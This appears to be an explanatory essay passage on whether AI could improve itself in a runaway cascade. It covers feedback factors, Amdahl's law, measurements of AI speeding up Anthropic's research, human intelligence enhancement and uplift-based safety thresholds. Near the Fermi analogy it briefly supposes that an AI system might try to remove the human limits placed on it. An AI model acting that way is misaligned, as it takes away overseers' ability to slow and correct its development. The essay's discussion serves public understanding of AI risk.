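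Suppose that *k* is constant and that every gain is a percentage of the group's original productivity. A first gain of *g* causes a further gain of *kg*, which causes one of *k*²*g*, and so on. The total is *g*(1 + *k* + *k*² + …), which comes to *g*/(1 − *k*) if *k* is below 1. Here is where a first gain of 50% leads:

| Feedback factor *k* | Total gain | Final productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 56% | 1.56 times |
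| 0.5 | 100% | 2 times |
| 0.9 | 500% | 6 times |
| 0.99 | 5,000% | 51 times |
| 1 or more | No limit | No limit |

A cascade can therefore die out and still have a large effect. With *k* at 0.99, the group becomes 51 times as productive before the gains run out. The total gain is extremely sensitive to *k* when *k* is close to 1. Nobody can measure a research group's feedback factor to two decimal places, so an estimate might have to range from a sixfold gain to an explosion.

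The factor doesn't measure how long each round takes. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first artificial self-sustaining nuclear reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Its *k* was 1.0006, and it doubled in strength every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, and without those the reaction would have died away. If the neutrons released immediately had given a *k* of 1.0006 on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky says that uranium isn't evidence about minds. But the arithmetic applies to both, and a tool that takes two years to build gives people much more time to react than a program that can revise itself overnight.

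### The part that tools don't speed up

Suppose that tools make a share *p* of some work instantaneous and leave the rest alone. The work now takes 1 − *p* of the time it used to, so the speed-up is 1/(1 − *p*). Tools that only make part of the work faster, without making it instantaneous, achieve less than this. Computer scientists call the principle Amdahl's law:

| Share made instantaneous | Greatest possible speed-up |
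|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 |
| 10% | 1.11 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 100 |

If struggling with the typewriter is 2% of the work of writing, a word processor that eliminates that struggle makes writers only about 1.02 times as fast. This restates Yudkowsky's point about hidden labour.

Engelbart could reasonably reply that writers reorganise their work around a new tool, so the computer also saves some of the time they spend on things other than typing. The share *p* can therefore be larger than it first looks, but it can't include working out what to say unless the tool can do some of that too.

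### Computing as a whole

Computing as a whole may be a better example than Engelbart's group, because people throughout the field use tools to improve other tools. Engineers need software running on earlier chips to design modern ones, and programmers use programming tools to write better ones. Nearly every office in the world now has computers, and most people carry one. Arguably, millions of people outside Engelbart's group have successfully carried out his plan.

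One of Yudkowsky's objections doesn't apply to humanity as a whole. A small group's gains are diluted because it may make only 1% of the progress it uses, but humanity makes all of the progress it uses.

Yudkowsky granted most of this. He agreed that computer mice did take over the world, but called this "a broad slow cascade" that mixed into ordinary economic growth. In an essay the next day, he added that computers verged on improving computers in a repeatable way, but that no person, group or country had compounded a lead in computing until it could take over the world. He doubted that Engelbart could have got *k* above 1 even by making his own chips and electricity.

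The 2013 paper uses the term "intelligence combustion" for a world in which *k* is slightly above 1. World economic growth has been roughly exponential for many decades, as one would expect if people's discoveries lead to slightly more discoveries each time. In that loose sense, people improving their tools set off a runaway process long ago, but each round was slow enough for societies to adapt. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this outlook to Hanson, who expected AI to raise the growth rate gradually, until the world economy eventually doubled in between a month and a year.

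Yudkowsky expects something more sudden from AI because it could use its gains to add hardware or improve its own algorithms. Humans have gained enormously from farming, science and computers, but have never been able to use those gains to make their neurons faster. This is a good reason not to predict an AI's growth from the history of human growth. It doesn't establish that the AI's *k* would be high, since each further improvement might take exponentially more work than the last. Yudkowsky calls that outcome the "intelligence fizzle".

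### When the tool does some of the inventing

Yudkowsky's 2008 reply made an exception for a tool that was itself a mind. If UberTool could automate more and more of the outside world's intellectual work, he wrote, it would be "a different story". AI companies' tools are now much closer to UberTool than anything Engelbart had, because they do part of the companies' inventive work and the results go into the next version of the tool.

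Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Suppose that writing code used to take half of an engineer's time and is now eight times as fast. If the rest of the job takes as long as before, the engineer is only 1/(0.5 + 0.5/8) ≈ 1.8 times as fast overall.

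Claude also does work that Engelbart's tools couldn't do. In one experiment, a team of AI agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The researchers scored results by how much they closed the gap between the performance of the weak supervisor alone and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method also didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

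Choosing what to do next was harder for Claude. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had chosen the wrong next step, and asked models to suggest one. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged the best model's suggestion better than the human's in 64% of cases, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. But this test favors the models because it only includes moments when the researcher chose badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

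By September Anthropic had devised a measure of how much of its AI research and development is done by AI, published in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and was at least a collaborator in over 90% and fully autonomous in none. The measure draws on about 15,000 tasks from the company's records, but Claude investigated how people had done each kind of task, and another Claude graded the degree of automation. Someone outside the company would want a human to check a good sample of those grades.

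If the 26% now took no human time and the rest were unchanged, the work would go 1/(1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times as fast. The real figure could be lower, because people still supervise the work that Claude leads, or higher, because Claude also speeds up much of the rest.

### Is the research itself speeding up?

More code and more experiments matter to this question only if they lead to better models sooner. METR tried to find out whether they do in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

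The twofold figure is uncertain. METR's estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and the estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still disclose its main conclusions, but outsiders cannot fully check how it reached them.

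A doubling would imply that researchers themselves had sped up much more than twofold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from the result. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment.

1. Models improve through better algorithms and through more computing power ("compute") for training. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before to double the overall pace.
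2. Researchers need compute to test their ideas. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, progress in algorithms goes up with the square root of labour. Two to three times the progress then takes about four to nine times the labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the necessary speed-up grows over time. Cotra's guess for now is about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits, though people have badly misjudged such speed-ups before, as METR's first trial with programmers showed. By the same reasoning, a modest speed-up for engineers has only a small effect on overall progress. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that engineers working 1.6 times as fast make AI progress as a whole only 1.15 or 1.2 times as fast.

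Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers speed up has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments. Counting that compute lowers AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to under 50%. In one of Tadepalli's models, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling the pace then takes about 3.5 times as much labour if compute is fixed, but only twice as much if compute also doubles. This is a serious objection to the 80% figure, although if the company bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers faster, AI still contributed to the acceleration indirectly.

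The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, has a simpler explanation for the faster progress of Anthropic's models. OpenAI's models also started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. AI agents were too weak at the time to have caused that change. Anthropic's models showed no such jump until late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same one-off benefit later. In that case, its progress would continue at the new pace but would not keep accelerating.

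Another measurement suggests this explanation is incomplete, at least for the industry as a whole. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines how well OpenAI's models predict text after their first stage of training. Their prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Reasoning training comes later and doesn't affect this error, so something else must have improved. But the result comes from one company's models, tested on that company's own code, and it doesn't identify a cause. Larger training runs or better data might account for much of the faster decline.

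AI is probably speeding up AI research, and by more than word processors sped up writing. It's much less clear whether each gain leads to another of the same size. We would need to observe several successive rounds to find out, and we can't distinguish a *k* of 0.7 from a *k* of 1.1 using two years of noisy benchmark scores.

### Could software do it alone?

The main disagreement about what happens next is whether AI can keep improving without more chips. In a "software-only singularity", AI systems improve AI with a roughly fixed stock of chips by using them better. Each improvement makes the systems better at AI research, so they find the next one sooner. Each round of improvement might take weeks if software is enough, but it takes years if it requires new chip factories, as it did for computing as a whole.

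In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in models' capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Epoch AI's earlier *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year. If better methods account for most of the progress, a shortage of chips for training may not slow it much.

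But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two views are compatible because a better algorithm can save a great deal of compute once found, but finding it may take thousands of experiments, each of which needs chips. With 100 times as much labour and no more compute, the formula that Tadepalli uses gives about 12.6 times the software progress. This is less restrictive than Amdahl's law, since more labour always helps a little. But an AI company with a million tireless researchers could still spend much of its time waiting for experimental results.

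*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes a still tighter connection, in which investment in compute drives algorithmic progress. This assumption rules out a software-only singularity, so the paper's model isn't evidence about whether one would happen.

Some algorithms also help only in very large training runs, so past progress that seems to have come from better ideas may have come partly from bigger computers. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that this weakens the case for a software-only explosion, but thinks the effect is small because AI companies probably measure their algorithms every few months, before the scale of training has changed much. Davidson wants the companies to publish the data that would settle this.

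Forecasts differ less than the arguments might suggest. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind says he and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project disagree mainly about the chance of a software-only singularity. Erdil gives it a 10–20% chance in the next three years because he doesn't think the evidence supports more, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. He thinks it is slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027, and that its current weaknesses, such as needing a lot of data to learn, will then disappear fairly quickly. Both think even Erdil's probability is high enough that the world needs a plan.

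Erdil's caution seems right about the present evidence, which shows an acceleration but not a self-sustaining one. But a 10–20% chance within three years is far higher than anyone should have given Engelbart's team. Yudkowsky's best objection in that case was that the team's tools did not help with the hidden work of invention, and that objection no longer fully applies.

### What would be exploding?

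Anthropic has already run into Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit the overall gain. Claude produced so much code that human reviewers became the bottleneck, so the company now has Claude check every change before it goes in. Anthropic found that this automatic review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

A runaway would require researchers to keep handing more of their work to their tools. For a laboratory to become ten times as fast, they can keep at most 100 of every 1,000 hours of work they used to do. At a hundred times as fast they can keep 10, and at a thousand times, one. People with unchanged brains can't do the remaining work much faster. Hiring more people helps for a while, but a company can't double its skilled staff every few months for long. Faster brains would also help, but better tools can't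 provide them.

By the time progress became runaway, machines would therefore be doing nearly all of the thinking that drove it. People might have started the process, and might still own the laboratory and decide what it works on. By Engelbart's definition, the human-tool system would have become vastly more intelligent. But replacing the company's researchers with others of similar ability would hardly change the pace, while replacing the model with last year's version would slow it drastically. This is machine intelligence under human direction, as in the case of the engineer whose program shortlists a single design.

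People could still direct the work in some form. Anthropic describes a future in which AI does most of the development while people set research directions and judge the results. If those two jobs make up 5% of the original work and people keep doing them as they do now, development can't become more than 20 times faster. That might well be enough to bring about the transition, but it isn't a runaway. To go faster, people would have to direct in less detail, perhaps by approving a year's research programme instead of each experiment.

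This limit could also be useful. Fermi controlled his pile with rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, and had one pulled out a few inches at a time while he watched the instruments. Reserving some of a laboratory's work for people would slow a cascade in a similar way and give them a chance to see what they were approving. Kaplan argues that, because alignment is uncertain, AI developers must not let AI systems build their own successors without human oversight. Yudkowsky pointed out that uranium doesn't try to push the rod back out. An AI system might try to remove the human limits on it, and so might a company that is losing to a competitor with fewer such limits.

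## Could changing the brain achieve what tools cannot?

Yudkowsky's main objection to Engelbart was that tools don't change the brain's hidden work. Some writers have concluded that people should work on the brain instead. Benson-Tilsen wants gains of 30 to 50 IQ points, and in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* sets a more distant goal of many people who are seven standard deviations above the average. A standard deviation of IQ is 15 points, so this would mean a score of 205, if any test could measure it. On a bell curve, about one person in a trillion is that far above average, and only about 117 billion people have ever lived.

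Benson-Tilsen aims so high because he thinks getting safely through the creation of advanced AI requires solving philosophical problems that nobody alive can solve in time. He also thinks the most capable people contribute far more than others, so large gains for a few people would be worth more than small gains for many.

He illustrates this with the number of people whose IQ is at least 160, about 1 in 31,600 on a bell curve. If a method adds 7.5 points, users who would otherwise have scored at least 152.5 now reach 160. They make up 1 in 4,300 users, so IQs of at least 160 become about 7 times as common among users. If a random 10% of the population uses the method, the total number of people with such IQs rises 1.6-fold. A method that adds 45 points raises everyone who would have scored at least 115 to 160 or more, which is nearly one user in six. Even if only 1% of the population uses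 it, the total rises about 50-fold.

The calculation counts only people above a high threshold, so it leaves out the gains, possibly large, that a country might see if its nurses, engineers and officials were all 7 points more capable. But Benson-Tilsen also doubts weak methods because most of them improve alertness or focus rather than general reasoning, and they don't add up well, since taking more stimulants eventually makes people perform worse. Small effects are also hard to detect, especially because people improve at IQ tests with practice. And if someone did find a method that slightly raised general intelligence, they could probably develop it into a strong one. He says he isn't very confident in any of this.

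### The methods and their obstacles

Anyone who proposes to raise intelligence by changing the brain has to explain why evolution hasn't already made the change. "Algernon's law", named after the mouse in a Daniel Keyes story, holds that if evolution could have made a change to the brain but didn't, the change probably reduced people's chances of leaving descendants, or at least didn't improve them. So a simple pill that makes everyone much cleverer without drawbacks is unlikely. But people now have resources that weren't available during human evolution, such as reliable food and metal wires, and they may accept drawbacks that natural selection would have weeded out. For example, a brain that burns many more calories would have been a serious handicap in a famine, but it would hardly matter to someone with plenty of food.

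Benson-Tilsen goes through these methods:

| Method | What it would change | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Gene editing in adults | Puts variants associated with higher IQ into existing brain cells | Editors reach too few cells and damage DNA, and many of the genes act only in childhood |
| Germline engineering | Gives a future child a genome with many such variants | Nobody knows how to reset the cell's epigenetic state, the chemical marks that control which genes it uses |
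| Signalling molecules | Restores childlike learning, or turns more brain tissue over to problem-solving | Side effects are unknown, and the brain may have lost the necessary connections for good |
| Brain-to-brain wiring | Adds fast links within one brain, or between two people's brains | Electrodes kill more neurons than they record, and implants have far too few of them |
| Neural transplants | Adds 100 million or more neurons | Surgery is risky, laboratory neurons are poor, and new tissue may not integrate |
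| Brain emulation | Runs a simulation of a scanned brain on a computer | Scientists know little about the slower processes in neurons, and the copy's values may drift |
| Support for thinking | Provides better tools, mental habits and research groups | Nobody can see the thinking that these are supposed to improve |

He favours germline engineering and says flatly that it will work. Gene editing in adults would help much sooner, because the recipients could already be scientists, but he optimistically estimates that it could raise intelligence by at most 2 or 3 standard deviations. He dismisses nootropics, brain training and ordinary brain-computer interfaces as "weaksauce".

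Brain emulation is the only method on the list that skull size doesn't limit, which is also why he considers it dangerous. A simulated brain is a machine that does cognitive work, and its owners can copy it and speed it up, so even a partial success could be a major advance in AI.

Engelbart's whole programme falls under support for thinking, along with the search engine, the text editor and the practice of mathematical proof. Benson-Tilsen ranks this category low for much the same reason Yudkowsky gave. If people can't observe how they think, they can't easily share a good technique, reproduce it or find out why it failed. Techniques that work also depend heavily on their setting, so a habit that helps one research group may not help another.

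His argument works well against note-taking systems but less well against AI, which can supply a good idea without anyone understanding how the user thinks. When he considers whether large language models could make people more intelligent, he answers only "no". That seems right for unaided intelligence, but the proofs of 2026 show how much a person can now get done without becoming more intelligent. A better reply would be that philosophy has no equivalent of Lean, so people need good judgement of their own to tell whether an answer is deep or merely fluent.

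### Choosing among embryos

Parents can already buy a weak form of genetic enhancement. In IVF, a clinic fertilises several eggs outside the body. It can then read each embryo's DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants to predict a trait such as IQ. The parents choose the embryo with the highest score, and the clinic transfers it to the womb.

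Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated how much embryo selection could raise IQ. They assumed that the genetic differences between a couple's embryos have a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points. The largest of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of ten embryos would on average be 1.54 × 7.5 ≈ 11.5 points above one picked at random.

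That would require a predictor that captured all of those differences. Branwen's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an analysis from 2016–17, estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos with a predictor based on common variants could gain at most about 9 IQ points. Real predictors are weaker still, though they have improved.

One of the best polygenic scores so far comes from *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026), which tested its score on 4,642 pairs of siblings in Britain and 736 in the United States. Without a comparison between siblings, a score could seem to predict intelligence when it really picks out children from richer or better-educated families. Siblings who differed by one standard deviation on the score differed by about 0.45 standard deviations in general ability, after a correction for the unreliability of short tests.

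Scores vary less within a family than in the population, by a factor of about 0.71 if couples pair up at random. The predicted spread among embryos is therefore about 0.45 × 0.71 × 15 ≈ 4.8 points:

| Embryos to choose from | Best embryo, in standard deviations above average | Gain with a spread of 7.5 points | Gain with a spread of 4.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 | 5.6 |
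| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 7.4 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 12.0 |

So a couple with ten embryos might now gain about 7 points, or about 6 without the correction for unreliable tests. Ninety more embryos would add less than 5 points.

There are good reasons to expect less in practice. The score belongs to a commercial product, and outsiders can't check its accuracy because the researchers withheld how they built it. A score built from public data did support their general conclusions. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* points out that scores for cognitive traits often lose much of their power when researchers compare siblings. The 2026 score lost only about an eighth of its power in the British sample, but another recent dataset showed a larger loss. Couples also tend to resemble each other, which can make their embryos more alike and leave less to choose from.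 The score also works less well for people whose ancestry differs from that of the people used to build it. Its effect in African Americans was about two-thirds of its effect in European Americans.

Many couples have fewer than ten usable embryos, and they usually care about more than IQ. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, a survey of the companies selling these tests, notes that the benefit depends on what parents select for. If a couple with five embryos gives equal weight to IQ and an unrelated health score, they get about 71% of the gain on each, so the 5.6-point IQ gain falls to 4 points. Parents may also find it hard to tell what they're buying, since according to Live Science (2026) there is no agreed standard for when a score is accurate enough to use, and companies rarely face consequences for misleading advertising.

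A gain of 4 points is real but far less than 50. Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next 50 years. They thought that sperm and eggs made from stem cells could allow much larger changes. A laboratory could then carry out *iterated embryo selection*, in which it picks the best embryos, turns their stem cells into sperm and eggs, combines these into new embryos, and repeats the process. Several generations of selection would take a fraction of the time a child takes to grow up.

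Benson-Tilsen estimates that if such methods raised an embryo's score by 10 standard deviations, its IQ would rise by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. Published scores explain more than 12% of the variation in IQ, so they correlate with it at about 0.35, which he rounds down to a third.

This extrapolates far beyond the data. Researchers measured the correlation in ordinary people, nearly all of whom are within three standard deviations of the average, and nobody has ever had a score of 10. Variants that help on their own might interfere with one another or cause illness when so many are combined. Benson-Tilsen thinks developers could reduce these risks enough for the benefits to outweigh them, but his evidence comes from people who are genetically quite different from the children who would be born. Even if the estimate is right, a gain of 50 points is less than half of the seven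 standard deviations he wants, so children could reach that level only if their parents were already exceptional.

### Wires into the brain

A brain-computer interface reads signals from the brain or sends signals into it, usually through electrodes. In 1993 Vinge thought that even a link carrying 100 bits per second would be very useful to stroke victims, who otherwise had to pick what they wanted from menus. He thought a link to the optic nerve might carry about 1 megabit per second, but engineers would have to understand the fine structure of vision and place an enormous number of electrodes with great precision.

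Neuralink's N1 implant now transmits about 1 megabit per second by radio, according to *Bidirectional Wireless Communication for Weakly Coupled Implantable Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026). That rate doesn't measure how much its users can express through the link.

The most thorough human result so far comes from one man paralysed by ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports that he used 256 electrodes implanted in his brain for more than 3,800 hours at home, and kept a full-time job. As he tried to speak, a computer turned the signals into text at an average of 56 words per minute. When he repeated sentences from a screen, the computer got more than 99% of the words right. In his own conversations, 53% of sentences came out exactly as he intended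 without correction.

In October 2026 Neuralink announced a faster result, according to IT之家's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026). One participant reached 75 words per minute in the first week of use, with 5.8% of the words wrong. For comparison, *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* gives 36 words per minute for typing on a phone and 160 for conversation. These implants can greatly improve life for someone who has lost their speech, but a healthy person would communicate faster by talking.

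Speech carries about 39 bits per second in each of 17 languages, according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026). If that corresponds to 160 words per minute, 75 words per minute is about 18 bits per second. At that rate, a megabit link would send roughly 55,000 bits for every bit of language produced. Engineers have therefore reached Vinge's higher figure for raw data, but users' language output is still well below his lower one.

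More electrodes may not close that gap. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second across many kinds of task, although the senses take in around a billion. Meister told Scientific American that Elon Musk could communicate no faster through a brain link than by telephone. Matt Angle, who runs the implant maker Paradromics and so has a commercial reason to disagree, accepts a limit of under 50 bits per second in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. Other researchers object that the limit doesn't apply to the unconscious control of movement. If they're right, a faster link could still give someone a much better artificial arm, but it's less clear how it would help with intellectual work such as physics.

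*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) explains why the raw figure is misleading. A device may record a huge amount of brain activity, but a computer can interpret only some of it, and the user may want to express only a little of that. A word can be active in someone's brain because they're about to say it, are reading it, or have just decided not to say it. The user has to choose and confirm what to express, and more electrodes don't make people form intentions much faster. But the paper leaves open whether the brain produces plans faster than the body can express them.

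Sending knowledge into the brain is harder still. The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book on AI risk, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* that screens already get information from the internet into people's brains, and that the visual system is very good at absorbing words. To do better, an implant would have to connect new material with the person's existing beliefs and skills in a form the brain can use, and nobody knows that "data format". Jiang similarly argues that one pianist's brain activity wouldn't work in another person, because it fits the first pianist's hands, hearing and years of correcting mistakes.

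Despite all this, investors have put a lot of money into merging people with AI. Merge Labs raised $252 million in its first funding round, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs*. The investors include OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded Merge. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* argues that technology becomes more powerful whenever people get a more direct way to express what they want, and that interfaces with much higher bandwidth would let anyone interact naturally with AI. Paradromics's first participant held a live phone call through her implant in 2026, and in the company's announcement Angle calls the device "the world's most sophisticated conduit between human intention and AI."

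Merging with AI could be useful even without a high data rate. The novices in the laboratory trial struggled partly because they couldn't describe what had gone wrong. An AI that detected a user's surprise or doubt might offer help before the user could describe the problem. That would be a valuable way to make AI easier to direct, but the AI would still be doing the extra thinking. Yudkowsky and Soares ask what use it would be to control ten computers by thought when an AI could control a million of them, ten thousand times faster.

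Benson-Tilsen prefers to connect brains to brains because neurons already work with other neurons, and programmers don't know how to write code that neurons could use. But he thinks a major effect within one brain would probably take more than a million connections, and current implants have fewer than 10,000. Linking two people might take about a hundredth as many, though he isn't sure it would make them much better at philosophy.

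### Can brains keep up with machines?

Yudkowsky and Soares want people to enhance themselves, but they don't expect enhanced humans to keep up with AI. They compare trying to keep up to building a cyborg horse in 1908 to compete with the Model T. Such a horse may be possible in principle, but cars would reach the same performance long before it did.

Time is the most obvious problem for genetic methods. AI companies release better models every few months, while a child conceived today would turn 23 in 2050, ten years after Erdil's median date for full automation. Even if a clinic could safely add 50 points tomorrow, the first of these children would probably start working in laboratories after machines had taken over the work there.

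Benson-Tilsen rejects confident predictions that AI will get there so soon, and he supports a pause in its development. He thinks delaying AI helps only if people have a way out of the problem, and that enhancement is that way out. A commenter on *New cause area human intelligence amplification* suggests building a safe AI first and then using it to develop enhancement. This would be faster, but it wouldn't work if people need enhancement to make the AI safe.

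Machines have an even greater advantage in copying. OpenAI put about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, and could have used more with enough chips. A laboratory might copy a genome, but each copy would need a childhood and an education, and might grow up to prefer other work.

Machines can also think faster. Most neurons fire no more than a few hundred times a second, and none of the genetic methods would raise that limit much. Vinge used the term "weak superhumanity" for a humanlike mind that simply runs much faster. He doubted that this was the most important kind of superhumanity, since a dog's mind wouldn't gain human insight from a thousand years of thinking. Enhanced people might have deeper insights than anyone now alive, but they would still think at roughly the usual human speed.

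The ceiling on human enhancement is harder to estimate. A brain has to fit in a skull, and Benson-Tilsen advises against going beyond seven standard deviations because of the risks of changing how humans develop. Seven would probably be enough to count as superintelligence, if the scale is still meaningful at that level. AI developers, by contrast, can keep adding chips and changing the design. Yudkowsky and Soares also worry that if neuroscientists began to work out how brains represent knowledge, AI researchers might use the partial findings before biologists had finished the work.

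Testing a new AI model takes hours or weeks, and developers can discard a bad one. Researchers who changed a child's genome would have to wait many years to learn how well that child could reason as an adult, and they couldn't undo a mistake. Any improvement based on the result would take another generation. Implants and gene editing in adults would give quicker results, but researchers can't experiment on healthy people's brains as fast as they can test software.

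This suggests that enhanced humans could bring about a transition, but a slow one. If IQ follows a bell curve, about 260,000 people in the world have an IQ of at least 160. Suppose that parents had a million children with an average IQ of 150 and the usual spread around it. About a quarter of them, or 250,000, would reach 160, roughly doubling the number of people at that level. A million children is less than 1% of a year's births. If intelligence at that level matters as much as Benson-Tilsen believes, science could speed up considerably once the children grew up.

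Enhanced scientists could then find better methods of enhancement, so the feedback factor *k* might exceed 1. But with genetic methods, each round would take 20 to 25 years. If each generation doubled the pace of research, it would be eight times today's after about 75 years. Such a takeoff would be even softer than the one Vinge described, leaving decades to notice problems and debate them.

It might not stay slow, however. People with much greater ability would presumably also be better at designing AI, brain emulations and anything else that runs on chips. Unless they chose not to build such machines, or the law prevented it, a transition that began with human brains would probably end with machines.

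## Can better tools and information make people more dangerous?

Genetically enhanced scientists would take decades to grow up, but anyone with an AI subscription already has better tools. Most users want to write code or pass an exam, but a few want to hurt people, and an AI with no aims of its own could help them.

### Thresholds based on uplift

Much of the knowledge that could help someone build a weapon also has harmless uses and has been in libraries for decades. If an AI model repeats a standard textbook, blocking the answer frustrates students and barely slows down a terrorist. AI developers therefore define some of their danger thresholds by uplift, the help a model gives beyond what people could get without it.

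OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy for deciding which models need extra safeguards. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must then put strong safeguards against misuse in place before it releases the model. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company said in August 2026 it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023. OpenAI was still applying the framework's definitions in September.

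Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar threshold for models that could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and use such weapons. Another threshold applies to models that can stand in for a world-leading specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop new weapons. Anthropic says "otherwise" could mean "in a world with access only to the best AI models as of 2023".

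Some thresholds don't use uplift. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human intervention. This criterion involves no person whose performance with and without the model could be compared.

Neither company says how much help is "meaningful" or "significant". AI Lab Watch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, complains that OpenAI's biology threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or 100% of them. If ten million people had the necessary background, 0.01% would still be 1,000 people. No trial of the usual size could detect a rate that low. Even if none of the 77 people with AI in the 2025 laboratory trial had succeeded, the true success rate could have been nearly 4%. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) similarly criticises another developer for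 promising to measure "material uplift" without defining "material".

Anthropic tightened its safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would give dangerous help to people with basic scientific training, although it hadn't established that the model did so. That seems the right burden of proof when a mistake could kill thousands of people, though it means that safeguards will sometimes block legitimate work for no benefit.

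### Compared with what?

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, quote a definition that measures uplift against "status quo tools", but the status quo keeps changing. Suppose that 12% of novices can do some harmless laboratory task with a new model. The numbers here are invented:

| What novices had before | Success before | Success with new model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
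| Books only | 1% | 12% | 12 times |
| Internet without AI | 4% | 12% | 3 times |
| Last year's best model | 10% | 12% | 1.2 times |

A company that restricts any model with an uplift of at least 2 would restrict this one if it measured uplift against either of the first two baselines, but would release it if it used the third.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a trial with an uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. If people already had Sonnet, adding Opus would give an uplift of only 2.53/1.70 ≈ 1.5 times. These ratios are rough. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), each group had only 8 to 10 people, who spent up to two days on a written planning exercise, and the control group had basic internet resources. Anthropic was the only one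 of the seven developers on the institute's list with any such trial.

Using last year's model as the baseline can hide a large cumulative increase in risk. If every release is 1.2 times as helpful as the one before, none of them looks alarming, but after ten releases people are about six times as likely to succeed. OpenAI and Anthropic avoid this problem by using fixed baseline dates, but nobody can fully recreate 2021 or 2023 for a control group. Ordinary search results now include AI summaries, and some of what people find online was written with AI.

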